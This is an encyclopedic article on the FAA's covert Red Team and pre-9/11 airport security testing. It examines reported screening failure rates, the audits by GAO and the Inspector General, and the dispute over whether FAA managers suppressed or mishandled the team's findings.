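# Ignored warnings from the FAA's security Red Team before the September 11 attacks

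## Airport screening before 2001 and the FAA's Red Team

The Red Team was a small covert unit of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US agency that regulates civil aviation. From 1990 to 2001 its agents posed as attackers at airports in the United States and abroad and tried to get mock weapons and bombs past security. They usually succeeded. After hijackers seized four airliners on September 11, 2001, and killed nearly 3,000 people, Bogdan Dzakovic, one of the unit's team leaders, accused FAA managers of suppressing its findings. Federal investigators later concluded that managers had badly mishandled the findings, but they found no evidence of deliberate suppression. Accounts of the affair often confuse suppression with mishandling, and both with the separate question of whether better use of the findings would have stopped the hijackers.

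### Who screened the passengers

After a run of hijackings, the FAA began requiring airlines in 1973 to screen every passenger and carry-on bag. The agency wrote the rules, approved the airlines' security programs and checked that they complied. Most airlines hired security companies to do the screening but still had to answer to the FAA for the companies' work. *Aviation Security* (2000), a report by the General Accounting Office, which examines federal agencies for Congress, describes this arrangement. Almost 100 companies employed about 18,000 screeners, who checked more than two million people a day.

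Airport operators, typically cities, counties, states or special airport authorities, had no jurisdiction over the checkpoints. They supplied police support and fencing and controlled the doors that led to the aircraft, though airlines often took over security in the areas they leased. The President's Commission on Aviation Security and Terrorism (1990) found that as many as 25 organizations might share responsibility at a single airport, and it wanted one federal manager to be accountable at each. By October 1991 the FAA had placed such managers at the largest airports, according to the Department of Transportation's *Recommendations of the President's Commission on Aviation Security and Terrorism*, which lists what became of the commission's proposals. In practice these managers monitored and coordinated, while the airlines continued to run the checkpoints.

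The FAA enforced its rules by sending agents through checkpoints with a standard set of test objects, such as guns. If a screener missed one, the agency could fine the airline up to $11,000. The FAA also ran tests with mock bombs that were closer to what a terrorist might build and harder to see on an X-ray, but it regarded these tests as training and did not fine airlines when screeners missed the bombs.

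CBS News' *How Secure Are Our Airports?* reported in the days after the attacks that airlines gave screening work to the lowest bidder. Wages were low as a result. GAO found that some companies at many of the largest airports started screeners at $6 an hour or less, and in places at the federal minimum of $5.15. At one airport it visited, screeners started at $6.25 while a fast-food restaurant in the same building paid $7. Dan Boelsche, who had managed screening at Washington's Dulles airport for the contractor Argenbright Security, told CBS News that he competed with fast-food businesses for staff.

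Few screeners stayed long. Turnover at 19 large airports averaged 126 percent between May 1998 and April 1999, so more people left in a year than there were jobs. The rate was 416 percent in St. Louis and 375 percent in Atlanta. It was 207 percent at Boston's Logan airport, where two of the hijacked flights began, and 90 percent at Dulles, where a third began. One airport trained 993 screeners over about a year and still employed 142 of them at the end. New screeners needed only 12 hours of classroom teaching and 40 hours of on-the-job training. They then spent their shifts watching for objects that almost never appeared.

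GAO compared this with Belgium, Canada, France, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom. None of the five had turnover above roughly 50 percent, and Belgian screeners earned the equivalent of about $14 an hour. GAO did not conclude that better pay produced better screening, because the foreign governments did not share their performance data. But a joint task force of the FAA and the industry had already blamed missed test objects on turnover, low pay and poor training in 1979.

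### Seven layers and three technologies

Checkpoints were one part of a larger system. In the 9/11 Commission's *The Aviation Security System and the 9/11 Attacks*, the staff of the body that investigated the attacks counted seven layers of defense:

- intelligence
- passenger prescreening
- airport access control
- passenger checkpoint screening
- checked baggage screening
- cargo screening
- on-board security

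Security was layered because every measure would have flaws, and an attacker who got past one would meet the next. This works only if the layers guard against the same attack, and by 2001 several of them did not. In 1990 the FAA still regarded hijacking as the main danger to domestic flights. After the bombing of Pan Am 103 and a 1995 plot to blow up a dozen airliners over the Pacific, officials shifted their attention to bombs, and the newer technology was used largely to find explosives in checked bags.

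From 1998 the FAA required airlines to run CAPPS, the Computer-Assisted Passenger Prescreening System. The program applied FAA-approved criteria to the limited information an airline held about each ticketed passenger and picked out "selectees." Airlines either scanned a selectee's checked bags for explosives or held them back until the passenger had boarded, on the theory that a bomber would not want to die with the aircraft. The rules required no further search of the selectee's body or carry-on bag. Witnesses told the 9/11 Commission that some officials defended this limit by saying the checkpoints were working.

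Airlines could scan checked bags with CTX machines, which detect explosives by computed tomography, the technique used in hospital CT scanners. The FAA certified the first such system in December 1994. Use of the CTX was voluntary until 1997, according to the Office of Inspector General (2002) at the Department of Transportation, the FAA's parent department. After that, the FAA required it for selectees' bags, but only where an airport had a working machine and a qualified operator available, and many airports had few machines.

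The third technology, Threat Image Projection, was software that inserted pictures of fictional guns and bombs into the image on a checkpoint's X-ray monitor and recorded whether the screener noticed. It was meant to keep screeners alert, train them, and give the FAA a running measure of their performance. Some early versions projected images at fixed intervals, so screeners learned when to expect them. Others showed a weapon when there was no bag in the machine, or a weapon larger than the bag. The FAA had planned to start installing 284 units at 19 large airports in April 1998, but hardware and software problems led it to buy new X-ray machines with the software built in instead. By March 2000 it had 30 of these machines at six airports.

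This delay held up a more important reform. In 1996 Congress told the FAA to certify screening companies, which would have made them answerable for their staff. The FAA needed performance standards to do this, and was relying on Threat Image Projection for the data to set them. It first expected to issue the certification rule in March 1999, then moved the date to May 2001, and still had not finished it by September 11.

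Several FAA witnesses called the agency's slow and cumbersome rulemaking the "bane" of aviation security. The commission's staff traced the problem to the FAA's "conflicting missions of both regulating and promoting the industry." This explanation is plausible, because an agency with both tasks has a reason to hesitate before imposing costs or delays on airlines. The certification rule is not a clean example, though, since faulty equipment caused at least part of that delay.

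Inspectors from the FAA's local field offices ran routine tests of airport screening under standardized rules, which the agency had adopted in fairness to the airlines and their contractors. An inspector had to put the simulated bomb in an uncluttered bag, turned so that the X-ray operator could readily see it. The results could support a fine because the screening companies knew the criteria in advance, but that also made the results a poor guide to whether screeners would find a well-hidden bomb.

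### Origin and charter of the Red Team

In October 1988 an FAA inspector reviewed Pan Am's security operation at Frankfurt and was troubled by its handling of bags that arrived from other carriers. The inspector wrote that only intensive manual work and "the tenuous threads of luck" held the system together, but concluded that Pan Am was meeting the FAA's minimum requirements. On December 21 a bomb in a suitcase destroyed Pan Am Flight 103 over Lockerbie, Scotland, killing 259 people on board and 11 on the ground. Investigators believed that the bomb had probably entered the baggage system at Frankfurt.

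Even then, Pan Am was slow to change. An FAA inspection in May 1989 found major violations at Frankfurt, and one inspector judged passengers there to be "at great risk." Many of the problems remained in August. The airline corrected them in September, within a week of a private meeting between its chief executive and the head of the FAA. The President's Commission on Aviation Security and Terrorism, which reconstructed these events, called the FAA "a reactive agency" and the security system "seriously flawed." It made more than 60 recommendations in May 1990, including one for stronger measures in several areas, such as the testing of security systems.

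In testimony to the 9/11 Commission, Dzakovic (2003) traced the Red Team's creation to that recommendation. The team's charter gives a slightly different account. According to the Office of Special Counsel (2003), the independent agency that receives disclosures from federal employees, the charter states that the FAA set up the team in 1990 to keep promises its Administrator, Admiral James B. Busey, had made in testimony to the President's Commission and two House committees. The two accounts are compatible, since both go back to the same inquiry. Oddly, though, when the Department of Transportation listed its responses to the recommendation on testing, it cited new rules on baggage and on access to aircraft and did not mention the Red Team.

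The team's manager, Leo Boivin, wrote its charter, "Concept of Operations," in 1994, when the team had been at work for four years. Under the charter, the program was to "assess that aviation security requirements are applied and effective under actual ..." and its tests were to be unannounced. A field inspector could establish that an airline was following the rules, as the one at Frankfurt had done in 1988, but the Red Team was supposed to find out whether following them would stop an attacker. The charter did not specify which tests to run, how to choose airports or who had to follow up a failure, and investigators found no other document that governed the team's work.

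The team had four to eight members at any one time, and colleagues considered a place on it prestigious. Dzakovic, who joined in 1995, had been a federal air marshal. Steve Elson, who served on the team for three years and left the FAA in 1999, was a former Navy SEAL. Agents hid their mock bombs in cluttered bags, as a terrorist might. They tested checkpoints and CTX machines, and checked whether airlines unloaded the luggage of passengers who failed to board. They also worked at foreign airports, where they needed the host government's permission and did not always get it.

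The Red Team's formal name was the Special Assessments Team, and it belonged to the Washington headquarters of Civil Aviation Security, the FAA division that regulated airport and airline security. It was part of a larger staff whose duties included turning the team's findings into new security measures and long-term policy. By Dzakovic's account, his manager reported to the head of the division, who reported to the FAA Administrator, so few levels separated the team from the top of the agency. Field offices, however, handled enforcement, and the FAA held that it could not fine an airline based on a Red Team test that went beyond the standard criteria.

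The team's mandate grew stronger twice in the following years. In July 1996 TWA Flight 800 crashed off Long Island. Many people at first believed, wrongly, that a bomb had brought it down, as FlightGlobal recounts, and President Clinton set up the White House Commission on Aviation Safety and Security under Vice President Al Gore. Before the commission had finished, Congress passed the Federal Aviation Reauthorization Act of 1996, which ordered the FAA to carry out "periodic and unannounced inspections" of airport and airline security to determine how effective the systems were and where they were vulnerable. The commission's *Final Report to President Clinton* (February 1997) called for more red-team testing, to be "incorporated as a regular part of airport security action plans," in a passage that Dzakovic later quoted to the 9/11 Commission. The report argued that frequent and sophisticated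 attempts to evade security were an important way to find weaknesses and anticipate what a capable adversary would try.

By early 1997, a charter, a statute and a presidential commission supported the Red Team's work, and all three concerned the duty to test. The charter did not specify who had to correct the problems the tests found, and the passages Dzakovic quoted from the statute and the commission did not cover what should happen after an airport failed.

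The Red Team stood down after September 11. At the request of the President and the Secretary of Transportation, the department's Inspector General temporarily took over covert testing. Later in 2001, Congress passed the Aviation and Transportation Security Act, which transferred responsibility for screening from the airlines to a new federal agency, the Transportation Security Administration. The new agency absorbed the FAA's security division and started a covert testing program that included no former Red Team members.

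## What the covert tests found

Most of the Red Team's mission files remain unpublished. Investigators from the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General reviewed them in 2002 and confirmed that the team had reported high failure rates "throughout its existence," but their report omitted sensitive security information and gave no percentages. The public figures come mainly from two former agents, Dzakovic and Elson. Dzakovic gave most of his to the 9/11 Commission in 2003. He had given a slightly different set in 2002 at *The Paul Revere Forum*, a meeting of national security whistleblowers. Elson spoke to CBS News and other outlets. Further details come from official letters and press reports, including The Village Voice's *Fear of Flying* and the Los Angeles Times' *Bag Scanning System Called Easily Foiled*.

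| Date | Place | Target of the test | Trials | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1990s, exact date unknown | Unknown | Screening, with a realistic mock bomb | 50 to 60 | 1 detection | Elson, to CBS News |
| 1996 | Frankfurt | X-ray screening of checked bags | 31 (60 planned) | No detections | Office of Special Counsel |
| 1998, or earlier | One large US airport | Access control | Unknown | About 85% breached | Dzakovic |
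| 1997–98 | US airports | Passenger checkpoints | Unknown | About 10% detected; 3% at one airport | Dzakovic |
| Several years before 2001 | US airports | Screening, with firearms | Unknown | Over two thirds got through | Dzakovic |
| 1998 | Probably San Francisco | Many parts of one airport | 450 | 4 catches | CBS News |
| 1999–2001 | US airports | CTX machines | Unknown | "Poor" detection | Los Angeles Times |
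| 2000–01 | A second European airport | Security with the latest bomb detection equipment | Unknown | "Equally abysmal" | Dzakovic |

The best-known figure, a 90 percent overall success rate for the Red Team, is Dzakovic's summary and not the result of any one test series. He told the 9/11 Commission that the team breached security "up to 90% of the time." AviationPros' *Ex-Employee Says FAA Warned before 9/11* gives the figure as "about 90 percent," first as fact and then as his claim. The many later repetitions add no evidence to his original statement.

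### Frankfurt, 1996

The Frankfurt tests are the best documented because Admiral Cathal Flynn, who headed Civil Aviation Security, described them in a letter to the German authorities on May 21, 1996. The Office of Special Counsel later summarized the letter. The bomb that destroyed Pan Am 103 in 1988 had passed through the Frankfurt airport. Red Team agents hid a simulated bomb in each of a series of suitcases and sent them through the checked baggage system there to test whether the X-ray screening for US airlines would catch it.

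The team planned 60 trials. Screeners missed the bomb in all of the first 13, and the FAA suspended the tests to give the airlines time to improve. A few months later the team resumed and got another 18 suitcases through. Flynn then ended the project with 29 trials still to run. Dzakovic, who worked on the project for six months, did not name the airport in his testimony, but his count of 31 successes in 31 attempts matches the letter.

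Even after 31 misses in a row, the screeners might still have been able to find such a bomb occasionally. If they would catch a fraction *p* of them in the long run, the chance of missing all 31 is (1 − *p*)³¹. This chance falls to 5 percent, the conventional cutoff, when *p* is about 0.09, so statisticians call 9 percent the one-sided 95 percent upper limit on the detection rate. Sixty straight misses would have lowered the limit to about 5 percent. That would hardly have changed anyone's view of security at Frankfurt, so on statistical grounds alone, Flynn had little reason to finish the series.

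The calculation assumes that the trials were independent and alike, and they may not have been. If only five operators had screened the 31 bags between them, and each always missed this kind of bomb, the tests would in effect have been only five trials. The upper limit would then be about 45 percent. The number of operators and machines that handled the suitcases is unknown.

The second round is more telling than the total because the airlines had been given months to improve and still missed all 18 tests. Those results put the upper limit on the detection rate for that round alone at about 15 percent.

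Dzakovic said that the FAA took no action to fix the problem and never sent the team back to Frankfurt to retest. The Inspector General disputed the first point. His office told the Office of Special Counsel that Civil Aviation Security had expected poor results, because the X-ray machines of the time produced blurry black-and-white images in which screeners struggled to tell items apart in a full suitcase. The division had ordered the tests to collect data that would help persuade Congress to pay for advanced explosives detection equipment.

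Other follow-up took place in Germany. Robert Blunk, who managed the division's region for Europe, Africa and the Middle East, worked with his inspectors to train the airlines' screeners, using still X-ray photographs of every suitcase that had held a mock bomb. Blunk also met the German transport ministry's most senior official to argue for several layers of security instead of one. According to the Inspector General, Germany agreed to develop such a system. Nobody told the Red Team about any of this, which helps explain why Dzakovic believed nothing had happened.

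Dzakovic also rejected the explanation for the failures. He blamed inattentive operators and considered the advanced machines the FAA wanted expensive and ineffective. The evidence on this point is mixed. The 18 further misses after a pause would be expected if the images did not reveal the bomb. But Blunk's training made sense only if a better-prepared screener could find a bomb in those same images, and the pause made sense only if the airlines could do better with the equipment they had. Dzakovic's account of a second European airport also supports his view. He said the team tested there in 2000 and 2001 and the results were just as bad, although the airport had the latest bomb detection equipment. He gave no numbers for those tests.

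The Inspector General's account therefore rebuts the charge that the FAA did nothing, but it does not show that the training worked. The FAA needed a third round of tests to show that, and there is no published record of one. The account also relies heavily on what Blunk and Flynn, who had both been responsible for the response, told investigators. The Inspector General's office said only that the German system was "reputed" to be highly refined.

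Dzakovic also claimed that the Frankfurt results were so bad that the FAA barred the team from testing in this way at any foreign airport again. The Inspector General found that the team kept working abroad, testing at London's Heathrow airport in 1996, carrying out a series of missions there in 1999 and returning in 2001. It is unclear whether any of these missions repeated the Frankfurt method, so the records neither confirm nor refute his claim.

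### Checkpoints, and why the field offices saw something else

In 1997 and 1998 the Red Team tested passenger checkpoints at airports across the United States. The operations staff of Civil Aviation Security had asked for the tests to help determine whether the FAA field offices' results were valid. According to Dzakovic, where a field office reported that an airport caught 90 percent of test objects, the Red Team found that it caught about 10 percent. At one airport, he said, the figure was about 3 percent.

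In his 2002 statement, Dzakovic had described the same series a little differently. He said agents got guns and bombs through the checkpoints at least 85 percent of the time in most cases, and 97 percent of the time at one airport. The two versions are compatible, since a 97 percent breach rate is a 3 percent detection rate. Neither includes the number of trials, which matters most for the worst result. If agents ran about 30 tests at that airport, 3 percent would mean screeners caught them once, and a second catch would have doubled the rate.

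Elson's account is similar. He told CBS News that many of the Red Team's tests produced a failure rate of 90 or 95 percent, while standard FAA tests indicated a success rate of 90 or 95 percent. Salon (2004) reported that his suspicious objects went undetected nine times out of ten. Both men had served on the team and could speak from direct experience, but they were also allies who had taken their complaints to officials together, so their agreement is weaker support than agreement between two unconnected witnesses.

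Elson gave a firmer count for the modular bomb unit, a replica of a sophisticated bomb that was hard to detect. Screeners detected it once in 50 to 60 tests, a rate of about 2 percent, with an upper limit of 8 or 9 percent by the same reasoning as for Frankfurt. Elson talked his way out that one time and left, so he counted the test as a success for the attacker. A detection rate can therefore overstate how often security would have stopped someone, because a screener who notices a suspicious object must still act on it.

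Dzakovic also mentioned a national Red Team study in which more than two thirds of firearms got past security. He said the FAA then canceled tests with firearms. The Inspector General's office later reviewed the team's binder of statistics and listed the team's special projects, but the list does not include a firearms study. The two-thirds figure may be the gun results from the 1997 and 1998 checkpoint series. If so, bombs probably got through more often than guns. That would not be surprising, because most people know the outline of a gun.

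The field offices and the Red Team could both have reported their results honestly, because they tested screeners with different bags. The field offices used uncluttered bags, in which the screener had to recognize a familiar object in plain view. The Red Team's bags produced crowded images, and the screener had to notice that something was wrong, often without having seen the object before. The same checkpoint could, for example, catch 90 of every 100 bombs in the easy bags and 10 of every 100 in the hard ones.

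Screeners learned in training what the test objects looked like. Elson described one standard object as a few sticks of dynamite with wires and a huge clock, usually in an otherwise empty bag. He had written to headquarters to ask whether the FAA had an agreement with terrorists that they would use a big, obvious bomb.

He also made the more serious charge that the FAA frequently warned airports and airlines of upcoming tests. If this is right, clutter explains only part of the gap. The two kinds of test differed in the object, the bag and perhaps the amount of warning screeners had, so nobody can say how much each difference contributed. To find out, the FAA could have sent agents the screeners didn't know through checkpoints with the standard objects and no warning. A high detection rate would have suggested that the bags and objects were the main cause of the gap, and a low rate that the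 warnings were. There is no published evidence that the 1998 tests included this comparison, even though the division had ordered them to check the field offices' results.

A field office test measured whether screeners met a minimum standard. Failing it was serious, because a screener who misses an obvious bomb will rarely find a hidden one. The covert test measured how likely screeners were to catch someone who had taken care to hide what they were carrying, so its results depended heavily on how hard the agents made the test.

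After the Transportation Security Administration took over screening, its testers switched from complete mock bombs to small bomb parts, according to AviationPros' *Most fake bombs missed by screeners*. A higher failure rate after that change does not necessarily mean that screeners had become worse. The same article reports that screeners missed about 40 percent of fake bombs in tests in the late 1990s, far fewer than the Red Team's results suggest.

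The Inspector General's covert tests after September 11 are the closest comparison, because his office described its techniques as similar to the Red Team's. The Los Angeles Times' *Audit Able to Beat Security at Airports* (2002) reported that screeners in those tests missed 60 percent of simulated explosives and 30 percent of guns. These results are bad, but clearly better than those Dzakovic described. Screeners were presumably more alert after the attacks, and the Red Team may have hidden its objects more cleverly. Former agents may also have remembered their most striking results best. Choosing among these explanations would require the mission files.

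The Red Team's figures, including the 10 percent detection rate, are also unreliable as national averages because the team did not choose its airports at random. However, the 1997–98 series covered many airports, so a few bad ones are unlikely to account for the pattern.

A report prepared for the FAA in 2001 warned that screeners' ability to detect possible weapons had "declined significantly" in recent years, according to OODA Loop (2005), a news service that summarized the 9/11 Commission's findings. The Red Team's published figures cannot confirm the decline because no two of them come from the same test at the same airports in different years.

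### Access doors and CTX machines

Dzakovic led a team that tried to enter restricted areas at a large US airport, from which someone could reach an aircraft without passing through a passenger checkpoint. A computer system that had cost several million dollars controlled access to these areas, but his agents got in about 85 percent of the time. He said that the FAA did nothing to correct the problem and never had the team test access control again at any airport.

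Dzakovic dated this test to 1998, but the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General found access control tests in the team's records for 1994, 1995 and 1997 and none for 1998. He may have misremembered the year, or the records may be incomplete. The result is plausible, because when the office ran its own tests at eight airports, its staff got into secure areas 68 percent of the time. In most cases they used no special skill, and simple precautions, such as making sure a door had closed, would have kept them off most of the aircraft they boarded.

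Unlike the checkpoint results, these figures measure access control, which depends on locks, badges, and whether employees challenge strangers. A high failure rate shows that intruders can get in, but not whether managers should replace the doors or retrain the staff. In November 1999, the FAA said that it had worked with the airports and that its tests showed they had fixed the problems. This was one of the few times the agency cited test results as proof of improvement.

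Dzakovic said that almost all of the team's domestic work after 1998 was testing CTX machines. The Los Angeles Times reported that these tests ran from 1999 until a few weeks before the attacks and found poor detection rates. Dzakovic gave no overall percentage, and the government classified the machines' actual detection rate. The Inspector General's report states that failure rates rose slightly after August 1999, when the team's manager told agents to give local FAA staff advance notice, but it also omits the percentages.

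A CTX machine scanned each bag and flagged suspicious ones, and an operator then had to decide quickly whether the threat was real. Suppose a machine flagged 90 of every 100 bombs and its operators wrongly cleared half of those. The airport would stop 45 bombs, and the covert testers would report a failure rate of 55 percent, although the machine had missed only 10 percent. A weak machine with careful operators could produce the same failure rate.

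Experts disagreed about how well the machines worked. The Inspector General had described the machines as effective and the operators as prone to error. But James O'Bryon, a former Defense Department official who had overseen FAA tests of the equipment, told Congress in October 2001 that the required detection and false alarm rates reflected what the machines could achieve, not what the industry wanted. He said that if the government had tightened the requirements by a couple of percentage points, few or none of the machines would have qualified. The Red Team's results could not settle the disagreement because the team tested the machine and its operator together, though that was the right way to judge the protection passengers received.

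No overall failure rates are public for some of the team's work. Besides its checks on the luggage of passengers who failed to board, the team tested whether screeners identified opaque objects in checked bags. It compared conventional screening systems with new ones in 1992, 1996 and 1997, and evaluated dogs trained to find explosives in 2000. In late 1998 it took part in a small study of Threat Image Projection in Reno, Nevada.

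### The 450 attempts

The most extreme result with a published number of trials is from 1998, when testers tried 450 times to defeat security at a major US airport and staff caught them four times. CBS News reported this days after the September 11 attacks, citing an FAA memo that Elson discussed on camera. CBS agreed not to name the airport and said Flynn had hired an outside firm to run the tests. The Village Voice later attributed the tests to the Red Team and identified the airport as San Francisco.

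CBS and The Village Voice were evidently describing the same tests. CBS reported that people passed through a checkpoint with pistols behind metal belt buckles and Mac-10 machine guns on their backs. The Village Voice quoted a memo, which it attributed to an airline, about a gun under a belt buckle and a Mac machine gun under a jacket. In both accounts, the testers also planted fake bombs in carry-on bags and among airline catering supplies.

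CBS is the more credible source on who ran the tests. Its report appeared first and distinguished this assessment from the Red Team's work, and its main witness was a former Red Team member. The Federal Aviation Administration's *Aviation Security Advisory Committee Meeting* (1998), the transcript of a public meeting that Flynn chaired on April 23 of that year, is independent evidence that the FAA was hiring outsiders to do such assessments. Rick Lazarick, an FAA official, told the committee about a two-year, $5.5 million program of vulnerability assessments at 14 airports, which the White House Commission had recommended. Most of the assessors were private contractors. San Francisco was on the list, with work due to start on April 27 and last four or five weeks.

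The assessor for San Francisco was the Naval Facilities Engineering Service Center, a government body that Lazarick said could "perform like a contractor." It is therefore the most likely to have run the 450 tests, but nobody has publicly confirmed this. CBS described the tester as a firm, not a government body, and Lazarick said that assessors sometimes ran "small-scale tests," which does not fit 450 attempts well. The airport is also uncertain, because The Village Voice, which identified it, seems to have been wrong about the testers. The safest reading is that an outside team ran the tests for the FAA, probably at San Francisco and possibly with Navy staff.

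Four catches in 450 attempts is a detection rate of 0.9 percent, with a one-sided 95 percent upper limit of about 2 percent. The larger number of trials makes this estimate much tighter than the one for Frankfurt, but it also assumes that the trials were independent and alike. They were not alike, since the testers entered baggage areas, lounges, ramps and aircraft holds, got onto catering trucks, and went through checkpoints. The memo that The Village Voice quoted reports seven passes through passenger screening with the belt-buckle gun. Checkpoint tests made up an unknown share of the 450, so the 0.9 percent figure is not a detection rate for checkpoints. The attempts were probably not independent either, because a team that found an unguarded door could use it many times.

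The Village Voice also cited a 1993 report of a test at San Francisco in which people without authorization got through security three times out of five. The rise from 60 percent failure in that test to 99 percent in 1998 is weak evidence that security got much worse. With only five trials, the true failure rate in 1993 could have been anywhere from about 15 to 95 percent, and the two tests may have covered different parts of the airport.

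If the 450 attempts were part of Lazarick's program, the airport had volunteered for them. Twenty-nine airports volunteered, and the FAA promised not to punish those it chose for anything its assessors found. The assessors briefed each chosen airport before they began. The volunteers may have been more confident about their security than other airports, and some of their staff had reason to expect a test, so neither the volunteering nor the briefing would obviously have made the result look worse than normal.

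Lazarick had read five draft reports from other airports by the time of the meeting. He told the committee that most of them found that "regulatory compliance at these airports is clearly present," with some exceptions. But the assessors had found attacks that were very difficult to stop, in some cases because no regulation addressed them. Bob Monetti, who represented the families of the Pan Am 103 victims, asked whether this meant the government was "fighting terrorism by regulation." Lazarick would not put it in those terms, but he agreed that the rules concentrated on certain routes of attack and that an airport would be more vulnerable to anyone who took a different one.

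## What auditors and reporters found

Government auditors described serious failures in airport security before the Red Team existed. Unlike Dzakovic and Elson, they had no personal dispute with the FAA.

### Screeners and the FAA's own figures

In 1978, according to GAO, screeners missed 13 percent of the test objects that FAA inspectors hid in carry-on bags, a rate the FAA and the airlines then considered "significant and alarming." By late 1986 the rate was 20 percent. GAO reported in April 1987 that screeners had missed the test object in 496 of the 2,419 tests that inspectors ran between September and December 1986, mostly at major airports. In October 1987 GAO reported that screeners had again missed about 20 percent of test objects, this time over ten months of tests.

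The auditors took these numbers from the FAA and did not validate them. But the FAA had little reason to exaggerate its own failures, and its standard tests were easy, so a careful attacker would probably have got through more than 20 percent of the time. The rise from 13 percent is less informative because the FAA changed its method and the number of tests between evaluations.

Results varied widely between airports. Screeners caught 123 of 124 test objects at one major airport and 24 of 71 at another. GAO withheld the airports' names. The gap is too wide to be due to chance. Screeners may have differed in skill, or local inspectors may have differed in how hard they made the test and whether they warned anyone, as Elson later alleged. In the region with the worst results, screeners who searched by hand missed 43 percent of the objects, so poor X-ray images were not the only problem.

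In July 1987 GAO urged the FAA to set a minimum detection rate that airlines had to meet. The FAA did so on October 1, and GAO closed the recommendation as implemented. Thirteen years later the FAA was still working on performance standards for the companies that employed the screeners, and GAO told Congress in April 2000 that the FAA and the airlines had made "little progress" in making screeners more effective.

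The fullest audit of the screeners followed in June 2000, but it contained no current detection rates. The FAA had designated its test results as sensitive security information since 1997, so GAO put them in a separate report with limited distribution. The FAA acknowledged that the results were unsatisfactory.

One comparison in the public version gives a rough idea of how bad the American detection rates were. In 1998 the FAA and a foreign government tested screeners in both countries with the same objects and procedures, and the foreign screeners detected the objects at more than twice the American rate. Since no rate can exceed 100 percent, the American screeners must have caught fewer than half of the objects. That is far below the 80 percent of 1987 and closer to what the Red Team described. The tests may have covered only one airport in each country, and GAO did not say what the objects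 were.

The auditors also found that the FAA had reported progress when screeners were getting worse. The agency measured progress toward its annual goal for detecting dangerous objects in carry-on bags by combining the results of two kinds of test, one with standard objects and one with realistic mock bombs. Between fiscal years 1998 and 1999, the detection rate fell for both kinds, but the combined rate rose because inspectors had used more of the standard objects, which were easier to detect, and fewer mock bombs.

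A made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose that in the first year inspectors run 50 tests with standard objects and 50 with bombs. Screeners catch 80 percent of the standard objects and 30 percent of the bombs, which is 40 plus 15, or 55 of 100. The next year the rates drop to 75 and 25 percent, but inspectors run 80 tests with standard objects and only 20 with bombs, so screeners catch 60 plus 5, or 65 of 100.

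FAA officials told GAO that the agents in the field chose the objects and that nobody had considered the effect on the total. This sounds more like carelessness than deceit. But when the auditors asked for separate goals, the FAA refused, saying that the Department of Transportation wanted to limit the number of goals it reported. The agency therefore kept a measure that would improve whenever its inspectors made their tests easier. The fall in both rates is consistent with the decline described in the 2001 report to the FAA, though the figures cover only one year and the size of the fall is secret.

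Some of the evidence came from real passengers rather than tests. Every year, some carried a loaded gun through a checkpoint at one airport and were caught with it at another when they changed planes. No tester had made these guns unusually hard to find. But the cases can't be used to calculate a detection rate, because nobody knows how many guns got through both checkpoints.

The Inspector General reported in March 2000 that more than half of the CTX machines in use for checked baggage scanned fewer than 225 bags a day, although the FAA had certified them to scan 225 an hour. CAPPS selected fewer passengers than the FAA had expected, so operators had little practice. When a machine sounded an alarm in FAA tests, operators often cleared the bag without searching it. The FAA had promised to study how many bags an operator needed to see each day to stay competent, with results due by the end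 of fiscal year 1999, but it had not done the study by March 2000.

### Secure areas and the FAA's reply

The auditors' own tests focused on doors, gates and identity checks. In January 1988 GAO reported that its staff had reached aircraft and the areas around them at most of the airports they visited, and that employees who saw the testers did not challenge them.

From December 1998 to April 1999, the Inspector General's staff tried 173 times to enter secure areas at eight major airports and succeeded 117 times, or 68 percent. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Investigators Breeze Through Gaping Security Holes at Airports* reported in December 1999 that success varied widely by method. Testers got in 71 of 75 times by following an employee through a door, but only 7 of 43 times through vehicle gates. The overall rate therefore depended heavily on the mix of methods they used.

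The testers also boarded aircraft 117 times. This matches the number of entries only by coincidence, since some entries led to several boardings and others to none. The aircraft was empty in 43 of the boardings, and in 43 more the staff on board never challenged the tester. Staff challenged a tester within three minutes only 18 times. In 12 cases, the testers were sitting in passenger seats, ready for departure, when they ended the test. They also set off 25 emergency exit alarms, and security staff failed to respond to 10 of them.

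The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Airport Access Control*, a summary dated November 18, 1999, divided the blame among airports, airlines, their employees and the FAA. It faulted both the FAA's oversight and some of its policies. According to the Los Angeles Times, one policy allowed push-button locks on secure doors where other people could easily watch someone enter the code.

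The FAA had known the early results since March 1999. That spring it ran about 3,000 tests of its own at 79 airports and opened 393 enforcement cases. It replied publicly that these tests "showed airports had fixed the problems," a statement that CBS News dated to November and newspapers carried on December 2. The Honolulu Star-Bulletin's *Security lapses revealed at Honolulu International Airport* (1999) quoted the rest of the sentence, in which the FAA added that the industry was capable of high compliance "once focused."

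The Inspector General then examined the FAA's data and found that the agency's agents had got into secure areas in 56 percent of their tests. The FAA had called its results "strikingly" different from the auditors' because it counted whether an agent spent at least three minutes on an aircraft without being challenged, which did not happen in 96 percent of its tests. But some of those tests, such as driving through a vehicle gate, could never have ended on an aircraft, and the Inspector General's testers had not been required to stay on board for any set time.

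The FAA continued testing over the winter. The Inspector General put the four series before Congress in March 2000:

| Period | Testers | Airports | Share of attempts that reached secure areas |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 1998–April 1999 | Inspector General | 8 | 68% |
| Spring 1999 | FAA | 79 | 56% |
| December 1999–January 2000 | FAA | 10 | 40% |
| February 2000 | FAA | 80 | 32% |

The FAA's claim was wrong. Its agents had got in more than half the time in the tests it cited, and they succeeded in 40 percent of attempts in tests that began within weeks of the statement. The Inspector General, however, slightly understated the difference by calling 56 percent "very similar" to 68 percent. With this many attempts, chance alone would rarely produce a 12-point gap. The gap may partly reflect real improvement and partly differences in airports and methods.

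The later figures also come from different sets of airports and count only entries that no employee challenged, so the size of the decline is uncertain. But the Inspector General accepted that aggressive testing had improved compliance. At one airport where employees were still letting intruders in, the FAA demanded immediate action, and the airport posted guards at the doors, which controlled access effectively. The FAA was therefore right that the industry could do better under pressure, though it had announced success far too early.

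About six months after the FAA's reply, investigators from the General Accounting Office (GAO) used false identification at two major airports, and staff waved them around the checkpoints every time, according to CBS News. CBS did not report the number of attempts. Because the investigators bypassed screening, the test did not show whether screeners could recognize a gun in a bag. GAO had found a related gap in 1988, which was that the FAA's screening policy could not ensure that airport and airline workers, or their contractors, did not carry weapons through.

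### Logan airport

In February and April 2001, the local television station Fox 25 broadcast investigative reports on security at Boston's Logan airport, where two of the hijacked flights began, according to the *Notes* to the 9/11 Commission's final report. The Village Voice named the reporter as Deborah Sherman and said she repeatedly got through security, but it did not say how often she tried or what she carried.

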